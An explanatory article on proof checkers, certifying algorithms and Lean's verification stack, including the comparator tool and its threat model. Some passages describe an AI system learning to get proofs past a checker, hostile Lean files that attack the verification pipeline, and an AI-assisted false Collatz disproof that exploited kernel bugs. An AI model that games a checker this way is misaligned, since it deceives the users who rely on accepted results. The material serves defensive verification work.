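# Proof checkers, cryptographic commitments and immutable policy contracts as fixed authorities for accepting machine-generated results

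## What does it mean to let a fixed checker decide?

A fixed authority is a mechanical procedure for accepting or rejecting results. It is set before the result arrives, and whoever produces the result can't alter it or argue with it. Proof checkers, such as the one inside the proof assistant Lean, accept a mathematical proof if every step follows a stated rule. Cryptographic schemes check that a file is the one somebody committed to or signed earlier. Policy contracts are programs, usually on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly), that use rules in their code to permit or refuse actions such as payments. With any of these, a person can accept a result from a stranger, a buggy program or an AI system without first judging the source's honesty.

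### Hard to find, easy to check

The idea works because some results take a lot of work to find and very little to check. The number 2^67 − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is an example. In the nineteenth century the French mathematician Édouard Lucas announced that his calculations indicated it was composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself. He announced the same of 2^89 − 1, but gave no factors for either number. Cole (1903) explained in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* that Lucas doubtless relied on his own test, which separates primes from composites without producing factors.

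Frank Nelson Cole, of Columbia University, went looking for them. He sifted the first sixteen million natural numbers and found nothing, which is unsurprising in hindsight, since the smaller factor is about twelve times larger than that. Every factor of 2^67 − 1 has the form 134k + 1, and ProofWiki's *Composite Mersenne Number/Examples/M67* gives k = 1,445,580 for the smaller one, so a plain search through candidates of that form needs well over a million trial divisions. Cole turned instead to writing the number as a difference of two squares, used small primes to discard most of the possibilities, and arrived at

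2^67 − 1 = 381,015,982,504² − 380,822,274,783² = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

The Mathematical Association of America repeats a story that Cole presented his factorization by working out both sides on a blackboard without speaking, and later told E. T. Bell that the search had taken "three years of Sundays". Neither detail is in Cole's paper. Checking the result takes one long multiplication, with at most 108 products of single digits and some addition. A computer can now find the factors in a few seconds, according to MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole*, but for numbers with many hundreds of digits, finding factors is still enormously harder than checking them.

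If Cole's multiplication comes out right, the number is composite, even if he had been a fraud or had guessed the factors. A reader who instead took Lucas's word would have been right about 2^67 − 1 but wrong about 2^89 − 1, which is prime.

### Acceptance as a formula

The untrusted person, program or AI system that submits a result is the *producer*. The *checker* is the program that examines the result together with its evidence and answers accept or reject. The *specification* is the formal statement of what counts as an acceptable result. Write

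C(S, x, e) = 1

when checker C accepts result x on evidence e under specification S, and C(S, x, e) = 0 when it rejects. In Cole's case x is the number 2^67 − 1, S is the condition that x is a product of two whole numbers greater than 1, e is the pair of factors, and C multiplies and compares.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses similar notation. It surveys algorithms that output a "witness", which is easily checked evidence, along with every answer. The checker takes an input, an output and a witness, and accepts exactly when the witness proves that the output is right for that input.

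A checker is *sound* if C(S, x, e) = 1 implies that x meets S. It is *complete* if, for every x that meets S, some evidence e makes C accept. A checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. Casting out nines, an old schoolroom test of multiplication, is complete but not sound. It accepts every correct multiplication but also many wrong ones, because it compares only remainders after division by 9. Both of Cole's factors leave a remainder of 1, and so does their product, so the claim passes. It would also pass if two digits of the product were swapped. McConnell and colleagues trace partial checks of multiplication back to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra.

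Users need a checker to be sound, but its completeness is mostly the producer's concern, as one of the survey's examples shows. A graph is a set of points, some pairs of which are joined by edges. It is bipartite if one can colour every point red or green so that each edge joins a red point to a green one. Such a colouring is evidence that the graph is bipartite. A closed loop with an odd number of edges is evidence that it is not, because the colours would have to alternate around the loop, which is impossible when the number of edges is odd. To trust this evidence, the user only has to understand why an odd loop rules out a colouring. It is a further theorem that every non-bipartite graph contains an odd loop, and the user can accept answers without knowing it. If that theorem were false, some correct answers would lack evidence and the user could not accept them, but the user would still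 never accept a false answer.

Convenient evidence does not always exist, and for many problems nobody has yet found a natural witness. McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms. They also prove that every deterministic program can be made to certify its answers in a weak sense with little overhead, if there is already a formal proof that the program is correct, but they concede that the construction is artificial.

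The *trusted computing base* is everything that has to be right for an acceptance to mean anything: the checker's code, the compiler that translated it, the processor it runs on, and the assumptions in the argument for soundness. The processor is included because hardware can be faulty. McConnell and colleagues cite a version of the Pentium chip that divided incorrectly because a lookup table was incomplete, an error that would have affected any checker that relied on division. A designer wants this base to be small and, above all, to exclude the producer.

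### How a bad result gets accepted

Suppose that a checker was in place and somebody nevertheless relied on a bad result. Either C ran and returned 1, or it did not. If it did, it ran either on the S, x and e that the user had in mind or on something else. And if it ran on the right ones, x either meets S or fails to. That leaves four possibilities and no fifth:

- C accepted invalid evidence, so that x does not meet S.
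- x meets S, and S permits a bad result.
- Somebody swapped or misattributed x, e or S, so that the verdict is about another item.
- Somebody used the result without an acceptance from C.

A checker can be unsound even if its code has no bugs. McConnell and colleagues describe a checker for shortest routes, where a program reports D(v), the cost of the cheapest route from a starting point s to each point v. The checker tests that D(s) = 0; that D(v) ≤ D(u) + c(u, v) for every edge from u to v, where c is the cost of the edge; and that every point other than s has at least one incoming edge for which the two sides are equal. If all costs are positive, only the true distances pass. Suppose instead that the edge from s to u costs 1, and the edges from u to v and from v to u cost 0. The true distance to both u and v is 1, yet D = 0 everywhere passes all three tests, because the values at u and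 v justify each other. The proof of soundness doesn't cover this graph because it assumed positive costs. McConnell and colleagues fix the problem by also requiring a counter that must rise along every zero-cost edge used as a justification, so u and v can no longer justify each other.

A bad specification is easier to produce. If the condition on the factors omits the words "greater than 1", the checker accepts 1 × (2^67 − 1) as evidence that 2^67 − 1 is composite. It also accepts 1 × (2^89 − 1) as evidence that 2^89 − 1 is composite, although that number is prime. The checker multiplies correctly in both cases, but its acceptance doesn't show that a number is composite.

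A swap occurs if the user wants to know whether 2^67 − 1 is composite but the checker receives 2^67 + 1, which is divisible by 3. The verdict "composite" is true, but it is about a different number from the one the user asked about. Anyone who built on Lucas's announcement was using a result without a check.

Each failure needs a different defence. Improving the verifier, for example with a smaller checker or a better proof of its soundness, addresses invalid evidence. Improving the policy, in the broad sense of whatever S demands, addresses results that S should have excluded. Cryptography addresses swaps and misattribution. None of these helps if a person or program acts on a result without waiting for the verdict. Preventing that requires designing the surrounding system so that a result can take effect only if it has been accepted.

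### Three different questions

A proof checker determines whether a statement follows from given axioms by given rules. A commitment shows whether an item is the one somebody fixed earlier, and a signature shows whether the holder of a particular key signed it. A policy contract determines whether its rules permit an action. People tend to substitute one of these answers for another, but a signed statement can be false, a valid proof doesn't show who wrote it, and a permitted payment can be unwise.

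A software signature can show that code came from a trusted person or compiler. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, called such schemes weak because of their "dependency on personal authority": trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. The criticism is fair if the question is whether the code is safe. A signature is still the right tool for establishing where the code came from, which a safety proof can't show.

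The formula covers all three, though soundness differs in strength. If a logic is consistent and its checker is correct, no valid proof of a false statement exists. A hash function maps data of any length to a short digest. There are more inputs than digests, so some inputs must share a digest, and the user relies on nobody being able to find two that do.

### Judges who can be persuaded

Human reviewers and learned graders (models trained to score work by people or other models) also accept and reject results. Neither is a fixed authority in the sense used here, because their verdicts can depend on things unrelated to S, such as the author's reputation, a confident tone, or an argument that sounds like good arguments.

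An example from the survey shows how reputation can lead people to trust a faulty program. In 1991 LEDA, a popular library of algorithms, added a program that tested whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without any edges crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent the developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a graph that the program had declared non-planar, together with a planar drawing of it. The algorithm was correct, but its implementation had a bug that took some days to find. McConnell and colleagues put part of the blame on users, who had accepted a bare "non-planar" partly because they knew that the underlying algorithm was sound. The drawing could be checked without trusting whoever had produced it. Mehlhorn and Näher then rebuilt the test so that it returned evidence for its answer, whether planar or non-planar.

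Repetition makes the difference worse. Say a reviewer passes one bad submission in a hundred, and a producer can send in 500 bad variants, each with an independent 1% chance. At least one gets through with probability 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Against a sound checker the figure is zero however many variants the producer tries, because there is nothing to find. (An unsound checker is another matter. Once a producer finds evidence that wrongly passes, it passes every time.)

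A learned grader with frozen weights gives the same input the same score, so it is mechanical and settled in advance, but it is still not a proof checker. Nobody has shown that a high score implies that x meets S, and the producer controls the text being scored, so it can in effect still argue with the grader by trial and error. Persuadable judges do have one advantage over a checker that applies S as written, because a good reviewer can notice that S is the wrong thing to check.

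### Where the idea came from

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn built the first of these systems for mathematics in general. Automath, set out in *Automath* (de Bruijn, 1968), is a language in which any text that obeys the grammar is meant to be correct mathematics. He later summarized this in *The design of Automath* as "whatever is said correctly, is correct", with no other norm. Each line of a text introduces a name, a definition and a category. Each proposition P has a category TRUE(P), whose members are the proofs of P, so a line that defines something in TRUE(P) proves P. A line that only introduces a variable in TRUE(P) assumes P, and a line that declares a primitive notion in TRUE(P) makes P an axiom. To check a proof, the computer works out an expression's category by repeated substitution and compares it with the category given in the line.

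In a 1973 lecture printed in *APLASM 73* (edited by Braffort and Kiremitdjian, 1973), de Bruijn imagined a vast encyclopaedia to which both people and machines could contribute, with every accepted entry safe for others to use. He did not claim to find proofs automatically. He left the ideas to the "Great Mathematician" and the final checking to a computer, which he said never gets bored and is "merciless" about small changes that human writers believe to be harmless. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, call Automath the first theorem prover that actually worked and trace a line from it to the widely used system Coq.

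Robin Milner's manual for Stanford LCF, *Logic for Computable Functions* (1972), describes an interactive program in which the user applies inference rules and the machine records every step with the assumptions behind it. Milner warns that the program does no type-checking and relies on the user to keep types consistent, which made the user part of the trusted computing base. Gordon explains in *From LCF to HOL* that stored proofs had been filling the computer's memory. In LCF's successor, built in Edinburgh, Milner therefore kept only the theorems, in a protected data type whose starting values are axioms and whose only operations are inference rules. Users could then write any search program, and a faulty one might fail to find a theorem but could not produce a false one. This guarantee still depended on the rules being correct. Early versions of HOL, a descendant of LCF, had rules for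 making definitions that seemed "obviously correct", but two users independently noticed that they could introduce contradictions. Extra conditions on the rules fixed the problem.

Proof-carrying code applied the same principle to software from untrusted sources. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a scheme in which an operating system publishes a safety policy, and the producer supplies machine code with a formal proof that the code obeys it. The operating system itself computes the statement that must be proved from the code it received, then checks the proof against that statement. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the code still obeys the policy.

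Necula and Lee tried this on four network packet filters, small programs that pick out which incoming traffic an application wants to see. When their prover needed no human help, it generated a proof in about 5 to 10 seconds. The checker, about five pages of C, took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds to check one. The guarantee holds only if the operating system calls the code under the conditions the policy states, and it covers only what the policy mentions. This policy limited which memory the filter could touch, listed the registers it had to leave alone, and required it to finish, so a filter that met those terms would have passed even if it picked out the wrong packets.

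Work on certifying algorithms developed in parallel, from Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan's research on programs that check their own output and from Mehlhorn and Näher's repair of LEDA, and it continues today. *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025), a talk at a seminar on certifying algorithms, applied the same accept-or-reject scheme to tools that verify software. A Lund thesis by Oertel replaces the separate checkers for different kinds of optimisation solver with a single reusable checker that has been formally proved correct.

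## How does Lean decide that a proof is correct?

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura started in 2013. In slides from June 2026, Lean's developers count more than 270,000 theorems formalized in it. Only the kernel, a small part of Lean, decides whether a proof is valid. It does this by checking whether a given expression has a given type.

### Propositions as types

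In an ordinary programming language, a value's type is the kind of thing it is. The number 5 has type "whole number", and a function of type A → B takes something of type A and returns something of type B. Lean also treats a proposition as a type, whose members are its proofs, much as de Bruijn did with TRUE(P) in Automath. Proving P means writing an expression of type P. A false proposition is a type with no members.

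In Lean, logical connectives correspond to familiar programming constructs. A proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof that every number n has some property is a function that takes n and returns a proof that n has that property. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* describes a theorem as a function whose parameters are the hypotheses, whose return type is the conclusion, and whose body is the proof.

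### One theorem, from source text to verdict

Take the statement p ∧ q → q ∧ p, where ∧ means "and". In Lean a user could write:

```
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

Prop is the type of propositions, and a colon means "has type". The lines after "by" are tactics, which are commands that build a proof piece by piece.

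The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes how Lean processes such a file. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. Macros then replace shorthand with more basic syntax, so that p ∧ q becomes And p q. Finally, the elaborator translates the result into Lean's core theory, a much simpler language that the kernel can read. While translating, it fills in whatever the author left out and runs the tactics.

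Here the tactic "intro h" assumes a proof h of p ∧ q, which leaves q ∧ p to prove. The tactic "constructor" splits that goal in two, first q and then p. The last two lines take the second half of h for q and the first half for p. Once the tactics have run, only this expression remains, called the proof term:

fun (p q : Prop) (h : And p q) => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)

The kernel receives the term and the statement. It already knows the types of the three components, for any propositions a and b:

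- And.intro has type a → b → And a b.
- And.left has type And a b → a.
- And.right has type And a b → b.

To find the type of the whole term, the kernel takes p and q to be arbitrary propositions and h to be a proof of And p q. Then And.right h has type q and And.left h has type p. The elaborator has already set a = q and b = p in And.intro, so its first argument must have type q and its second must have type p. Both do, and the result has type And q p. The whole term is therefore a function that takes any p, any q and any proof of And p q, and returns a proof of And q p. The kernel checks that the function's type matches the theorem's statement, then records the theorem under its name so that later proofs can cite it.

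If the two halves were the wrong way round, And.intro would receive a proof of p where it needs a proof of q. The kernel would reject the term because nothing makes two arbitrary propositions equal. In an example from de Moura's slides, *Lean*, one proves that 3 is odd by supplying a k with 3 = 2k + 1. Lean accepts the proof with k = 1 and rejects the one with k = 2.

In the notation C(S, x, e), x is the statement and e is the proof term. S requires x to follow from the permitted axioms by the rules of the core theory.

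### When two types count as the same

In that example the types matched symbol for symbol, but often they don't. The simplest proof of an equation, rfl (short for reflexivity), shows that a thing equals itself. It proves 4 = 4, but Lean also accepts it as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4, because the kernel computes 2 + 2 and gets 4. Two expressions are *definitionally equal* if the kernel's rules for computing and comparing are enough to show that they are the same. These rules include unfolding definitions and substituting arguments into functions. The kernel can call GMP, an arithmetic library, for large whole numbers, so GMP is part of the trusted computing base.

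A further rule, proof irrelevance, makes any two proofs of the same proposition definitionally equal. This is convenient because mathematicians rarely care which proof of a lemma they are using, but it means the kernel must restrict what can be extracted from a proof. For example, a proof that some even number exists contains a specific number, such as 2 or 4. A proof containing 2 and a proof containing 4 are equal under the rule, so if the kernel allowed the number to be extracted, 2 and 4 would be equal as well. The kernel therefore accepts And.left, which extracts a proof from a proof, but rejects a projection that extracts data from a proof.

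According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*, the kernel's test for definitional equality is sound but incomplete, so it can miss an equality that holds. For example, it might equate a with b and b with c but not a with c. A missed equality can make the kernel reject a valid proof, but not accept an invalid one. The kernel also stores the results of earlier comparisons to save time, so soundness depends on those stored results as well as on the rules.

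Most of Lean's objects belong to *inductive types*, which a user declares by listing the ways to construct their members. A natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. From the declaration the kernel generates a recursor, the general tool for defining functions on the type and proving things about its members. For natural numbers it takes a value z for zero and a step s, and it computes as follows:

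rec(z, s, 0) = z
rec(z, s, n + 1) = s(n, rec(z, s, n))

Using a recursor to produce proofs is ordinary induction. The proposition False is an inductive type with no constructors, so its recursor has no cases to cover and turns a proof of False into a member of any type. One accepted proof of False is therefore enough to prove every other statement.

The kernel has to refuse some declarations for the same reason. Suppose a type Bad had a single constructor, mk, which builds a member of Bad from any function of type Bad → False. Every member of Bad would then contain such a function, and applying that function to the member itself would prove False. These steps define a function g of type Bad → False, so mk g is a member of Bad, and g (mk g) is a proof of False with no assumptions. The kernel blocks this by forbidding the new type to appear to the left of an arrow in the type of a constructor's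 argument. The check is harder when the new type is nested inside another one, as in a tree whose branches form a list of trees.

### The large part that nobody has to trust

Parsers, macros, tactics and the elaborator make up most of Lean, but a bug in any of them is mostly harmless to soundness. *The Lean Language Reference* explains that a faulty tactic doesn't endanger the system as a whole, because every tactic has to produce a term that the kernel then checks. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book about the kernel, adds that an arbitrarily complicated program can search for a proof without enlarging the trusted code. The same applies to an AI system that writes tactics or terms. The book warns, however, that while a proof about a program relies on the kernel, the claim that the compiled program behaves as proved relies on the compiler too.

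Isabelle, another proof assistant, gets the same separation from Milner's LCF design, in which only the inference rules can create a theorem. By default, it carries out the steps of a proof without keeping a full record of them, though it can record proof terms on request. Lean keeps a proof term for each theorem, so a separate program can check that term later.

Rocq, formerly called Coq, is closer to Lean. Both are based on versions of the Calculus of Inductive Constructions, a type theory with dependent functions and inductive types. Carneiro (2025) writes in *Lean4Lean* that Lean's designers wanted a leaner kernel with simpler primitives, partly because of periodic reports of unsoundness in Rocq, whose kernel has many interacting features. For example, Rocq's kernel accepts recursive functions directly and must check that they terminate, whereas Lean translates them into more basic terms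 before they reach the kernel. Lean's kernel has had soundness bugs too, although its developers had advertised the simpler design and the availability of external checkers as reasons to expect less trouble, which was reasonable.

### Axioms and unfinished proofs

The kernel checks that a theorem follows from axioms, so its verdict depends on which axioms the proof used. The chapter on axioms in Lean's manual singles out three as important parts of how people do mathematics in Lean:

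- propext, or propositional extensionality, makes two propositions equal if each implies the other: (a ↔ b) → a = b.
- Classical.choice produces a member of any type that is known to have one: Nonempty α → α.
- Quot.sound lets a user merge objects that a chosen relation r connects: if r a b holds, then a and b become equal in the merged type. One can use it to treat the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) as the same fraction.

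Together, the three axioms give ordinary classical mathematics, including the law that every proposition is either true or false. Choice asserts that a member exists but gives no way to compute it, so a definition that relies on it may not run as a program. A proof can use all three axioms without affecting the code around it. For example, the manual defines a function that returns the next odd number. The automatic proof that the answer is odd relies on all three axioms, yet the function compiles and runs. The theorem swap_and needs no axioms.

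Users often leave gaps in a proof while they work. The word "sorry" can fill any gap, and Lean translates it into an axiom called sorryAx, which proves whatever the gap requires. The kernel accepts the resulting term because it follows from that axiom. Anyone can therefore detect an unfinished proof by checking whether the theorem depends on sorryAx, even when the gap is several theorems away.

### Running the computation outside the kernel

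Lean can settle some statements by computation. Its decide tactic takes a statement that has a yes-or-no procedure, evaluates the procedure by the rules of the core theory, and turns a "yes" into a proof. This is safe but can be slow. With the option "+native", Lean compiles the procedure to machine code, runs it, and adopts the answer as an axiom.

The kernel never checks that computation, so the compiler becomes part of the trusted computing base. So does every annotation in a library that tells the compiler to substitute a faster implementation for a definition. If a substitute disagrees with the definition on even one input, a user may be able to prove something false. Lean reported that such a proof relied on the compiler. In *ofReduceBool and all that*, Mario Carneiro (2025) objected that it really relied on "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". He thought the report was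 useful only for confirming that a proof did not use native evaluation.

Until version 4.28.0, all such proofs showed the same axiom, Lean.trustCompiler, and the kernel called the compiler during checking. In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced a change that took effect in version 4.29.0. The tactic still gets its results from compiled code, but it now runs the computation itself and adds one axiom for each result, whose name identifies the theorem and the tactic. A reader can see which results the proof assumes and trace each one to the line that produced it.

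The amount of extra trust depends on who chose the computation. The tactic bv_decide, which proves facts about fixed-width binary numbers, calls an outside solver that returns a certificate, then runs its own compiled code to verify the certificate. Kim Morrison noted in Breitner's thread that the user has to trust only the verification code, not the solver. The manual describes such uses as generally trustworthy because the extra code is fixed and vetted. That reason doesn't apply when a producer is free to pick any computation and any substitute implementation.

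### Honest mistakes and hostile files

A Lean file can run programs while Lean elaborates it. Tactics are programs, and an author can define new ones in the same file. Even if the kernel is small and correct, the producer's code can run on the user's computer before, during and after the kernel's check. That code could change what the screen displays or interfere with the files that record the result.

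For this reason, The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones. An honest author is trying to create a valid proof but may make mistakes, including in custom tactics. Malicious code is meant to trick the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs in the malicious class. The AI system may not intend to deceive anyone, but if it was trained to get proofs past a checker, it can learn whatever makes the checker accept, and a user who hasn't read the output can't tell whether it is honest or malicious.

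The manual describes four levels of checking, each of which excludes more than the one before.

Two blue ticks appear beside a theorem in the editor once Lean has elaborated its statement and the kernel has accepted a proof. They rule out an incomplete proof of that theorem, an explicit "sorry" in it, honest bugs in tactics, and unfinished background checking. Building the file from the command line without errors or warnings gives the same assurance. The user must still trust that the formal statement has its intended meaning, that imported library authors were honest and checked their own statements, and that nobody declared a bad axiom. The ticks appear even if the theorem relies on an unfinished lemma from elsewhere.

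The command "#print axioms", followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. If the list contains only the three standard axioms, the proof has no gaps and uses no custom axioms, even through other theorems. Readers still have to trust that the statement means what it is supposed to mean and that the library authors were honest. The command also runs inside the Lean session it reports on, and Jason Rute, who works on AI for theorem proving, has mentioned a bug that made it report no axioms for a proof that used some.

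**lean4checker** reads the declarations that Lean stores in compiled .olean files when it builds a project, and passes them through the kernel again. It catches bugs in how Lean tracks what the kernel has accepted, for example when Lean processes several proofs in parallel, and tactics that add an unchecked theorem to the record. With the option "--fresh", it also replays the imported material. According to the original tool's deprecation notice, Lean has included it since version 4.28.0 under the name leanchecker, and it is not an external verifier because it uses Lean's own kernel.

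The replay assumes that the compiled files are well formed, and an attacker could craft one that isn't. It also runs after the build, when hostile code may already have compromised the computer. It has no independent record of what the user wanted proved, so it can't detect that a file has changed the meaning of the symbols in the statement. According to the manual, this level of checking therefore requires users to believe that library authors are not "very cunningly malicious".

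**Comparator**, the fourth level, is for files from a determined adversary. An earlier edition of *Validating a Lean Proof* recommended it for proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards. The current edition adds unaligned AI to the list.

### How comparator works

The Lean FRO, the nonprofit organisation that develops Lean, wrote comparator to support the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems solve olympiad-style mathematics problems. The user and the producer each supply a file. The user's file, the challenge, states the theorem and has a placeholder for the proof. The producer's file, the solution, states the same theorem with a claimed proof. The user also lists the theorems to check and the axioms to allow. Lean's *Comparator* documentation gives the procedure:

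1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do. Code in the sandbox can read the whole file system, but can write only to the project's build directory and the system's device directory.
2. In a second sandbox, which can't write to the build directory, a program called lean4export converts the compiled challenge into a plain list of declarations.
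3. Comparator builds and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It compares the two lists. The statement of each target theorem must be the same in both, and so must every definition that the statement uses, directly or through other definitions.
5. It checks that the proofs use no axiom outside the permitted list.
6. It replays the whole solution in Lean's kernel.
7. If the user has turned on the option, it also passes the solution to nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

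The comparison in step 4 catches swapped definitions. Suppose the challenge is to prove that 2^67 − 1 is composite, and the solution drops "greater than 1" from the definition of "composite". The theorem would read the same in both files, and the kernel would accept the proof, but Comparator rejects it because the definitions differ. Comparator checks definitions symbol by symbol, so it also rejects one that is worded differently but means the same. A producer can avoid this by copying the definition from the challenge.

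Henrik Böving, comparator's developer, explained the reasons for the other steps in *FRO's new verifier*, a discussion opened by Rute (2025). Compiled Lean files contain memory addresses that a program follows without checking, so a malicious file might take control of the program that loads it. If that program were comparator, the attacker could make it print "accept". A separate exporter limits the damage because, even if compromised, it can only send comparator a list of declarations, which comparator checks like any other. The replay can run in the same process as comparator because the worst outcome at that stage is that the kernel accepts something it should reject, and running the kernel elsewhere would not prevent that.

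In the same discussion, Joseph Myers asked about solutions that alter Lean's most basic built-in definitions. Böving conceded that the version he was describing could miss a change to a definition that didn't appear in the challenge, though he considered the attack unlikely. According to the current documentation, comparator always compares the built-in definitions that the kernel treats specially.

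Böving counted 176 lines of code in the core logic, excluding the protective layers. One check took about 20 seconds on a single processor core, including a fresh kernel check of all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. That is acceptable for a final verdict but slow for training AI systems, where expensive processors sit idle until the results arrive. Rute and Jannis Limperg asked for a fast mode that would treat Mathlib as already checked. Böving resisted because "it passed the checker" would then have several meanings. Limperg replied that clear documentation and a secure default would solve that problem, and that without an official fast mode others would build their own. Niels Voss suggested giving any fast version a different name.

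### What comparator still assumes

Comparator's guarantee depends partly on what the user does. The user must control or trust the project's build settings and everything the challenge file imports. The user must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because its code could have altered the challenge, and must not run comparator from an account with administrator privileges. Comparator also requires the correct versions of the sandbox and the exporter to be installed.

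The sandbox must be secure, so the trusted computing base includes the operating system and the hardware. The sandboxing program has a known weakness. The recommended command includes a setting that guards against it, and a fix in Linux 7.1 is due to remove it. Users can avoid relying on the sandbox for the build if they obtain a fully built copy of the solution by another safe route.

The current manual adds that Lean's logic must be sound, that comparator's own code must connect the stages properly, and that the challenge must state what the user meant. To check the challenge, it recommends inspecting the statement and every definition used in it, especially any custom notation. Challenges that leave a definition for the producer to fill in always need a further reviewer.

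Comparator originally used only Lean's official kernel, so the manual listed that kernel's correctness as a condition. In the current edition, the condition is only that no single bug affects all the checkers in use. If Lean's kernel and nanoda must both accept a proof, one correct kernel is enough to stop a false one. But nanoda is optional, and the sample configuration leaves it off, so anyone who copies the sample still depends on the official kernel alone. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists kernel flaws that affected comparator's users unless they also ran an external checker. The release notes for version 4.34.0, a month later, describe an invalid proof that nanoda had also accepted.

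## How could a false theorem get past the proof checker?

If Lean accepts a false theorem, the mistake can be in one of three places. The logic may be inconsistent, so that its rules allow a proof of False. The kernel may apply the rules incorrectly. Or another program, such as the compiler, may give the kernel or the user wrong information. Nobody has found a contradiction in Lean's logic, but in the summer of 2026 people found several bugs in the kernel and the code around it, often with help from AI systems.

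### Could the logic be inconsistent?

In the early 1970s the logician Jean-Yves Girard found a contradiction in type theories that have a type of all types, itself included. Lean avoids this contradiction with a hierarchy of universes. Type 0 contains ordinary types such as the natural numbers, Type 1 contains Type 0, and so on, so no universe contains itself.

Blocking one known paradox doesn't rule out others. Mario Carneiro's *Lean's Type Theory* goes further, showing that Lean is consistent if, for every whole number n, ZFC stays consistent when one adds the assumption that n inaccessible cardinals exist. The published version of *Lean4Lean* restates this result. ZFC is the standard set theory in which mathematicians usually take their proofs to be expressible. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones never reach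 it. The sets below it, taken by themselves, satisfy all the axioms of ZFC.

The argument translates Lean into set theory. Each type becomes a set, and each member of the type becomes an element of that set. A false proposition becomes the empty set, and a true one becomes a set with one element, which fits Lean's rule that all proofs of a proposition are equal. Each universe becomes the set of all sets of rank below some inaccessible cardinal. One then checks each of Lean's rules to show that whenever the rules give an expression e the type A, the element for e belongs to the set for A. A Lean proof of False would therefore produce an element of the empty set, which is impossible. Any single proof mentions only finitely many universes, so finitely many inaccessible cardinals are enough for it.

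ZFC can't prove that inaccessible cardinals exist, so the assumption goes beyond ordinary mathematics. Set theorists consider it mild, since they have worked with inaccessible cardinals and far stronger assumptions for decades without finding a contradiction. A contradiction in Lean's logic would yield one in these set theories, and the reverse is also true, so trusting Lean's logic carries the same risk as trusting the set theories.

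Carneiro proved this theorem for the type theory of Lean 3. Lean 4 added nested inductive types to the kernel, along with a rule that any member s of a structure equals the structure rebuilt from its components, s = mk(s.1, …, s.n). In an earlier version of *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) wrote that these changes affect the theory significantly and that his proof no longer applies directly, though other work covers some of them. Lean 4 therefore lacks a complete proof of the theorem, but there is no accompanying evidence of a contradiction.

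### Why Lean can't certify itself

It would be convenient if Lean could prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that it can't, unless it is inconsistent.

Let T be a system whose proofs a computer can check and which contains enough arithmetic to describe them. Con(T) is the statement that T has no proof of a contradiction. Gödel constructed a sentence G that is equivalent, within T, to "T has no proof of G". If T proved G, a computer could check that proof step by step. T can reproduce this calculation, so T would also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. So if Con(T) is true, T has no proof of G.

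T is strong enough to carry out the argument in the last paragraph, so it proves Con(T) → G. If T is consistent, it doesn't prove G, so it can't prove Con(T) either.

Lean is such a system, so any proof that it is consistent must assume something Lean cannot prove. Carneiro's assumption about inaccessible cardinals is one example. Even if Lean could prove its own consistency, the proof would not show that Lean is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency.

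Gödel's theorem still allows a more modest proof, inside Lean, that a particular program follows Lean's rules correctly. If the program does follow them, its errors can come only from the rules themselves.

### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The trouble has been in the programming. The best-known case concerns the Collatz conjecture, an open problem nearly a century old. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you keep applying the same rule, which is to halve the number if it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 if it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1.

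On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It had no gaps marked "sorry", and although it was invalid, both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, Chris Bailey's independent kernel, accepted it. Leonardo de Moura traced the incident to two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel, in an account that the forum user skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

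The bug in Lean's kernel involved nested inductive types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. Lean 3 translated these into simpler types before they reached the kernel. According to Carneiro, that translation was slow and didn't cover every case, so Lean 4 moved the work into the kernel. For each nested type, the kernel creates an auxiliary type to replace the inner one ("list of trees" in the example) and checks the auxiliary type.

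A type can take parameters, such as "tree" in "list of trees". A parameter is a phantom if none of the type's constructors uses it. The kernel checked only the auxiliary type, which omits phantom parameters, so it never checked the expressions supplied for them. If one of those expressions broke the typing rules, it could lead to a proof of False.

Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks phantom parameters and reports an error. The producer had to use a metaprogram, which is code that runs while Lean processes a file, to send the declaration straight to the kernel. The elaborator's check made accidents unlikely but didn't protect against a hostile file. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) states that the bug worked even against users of comparator.

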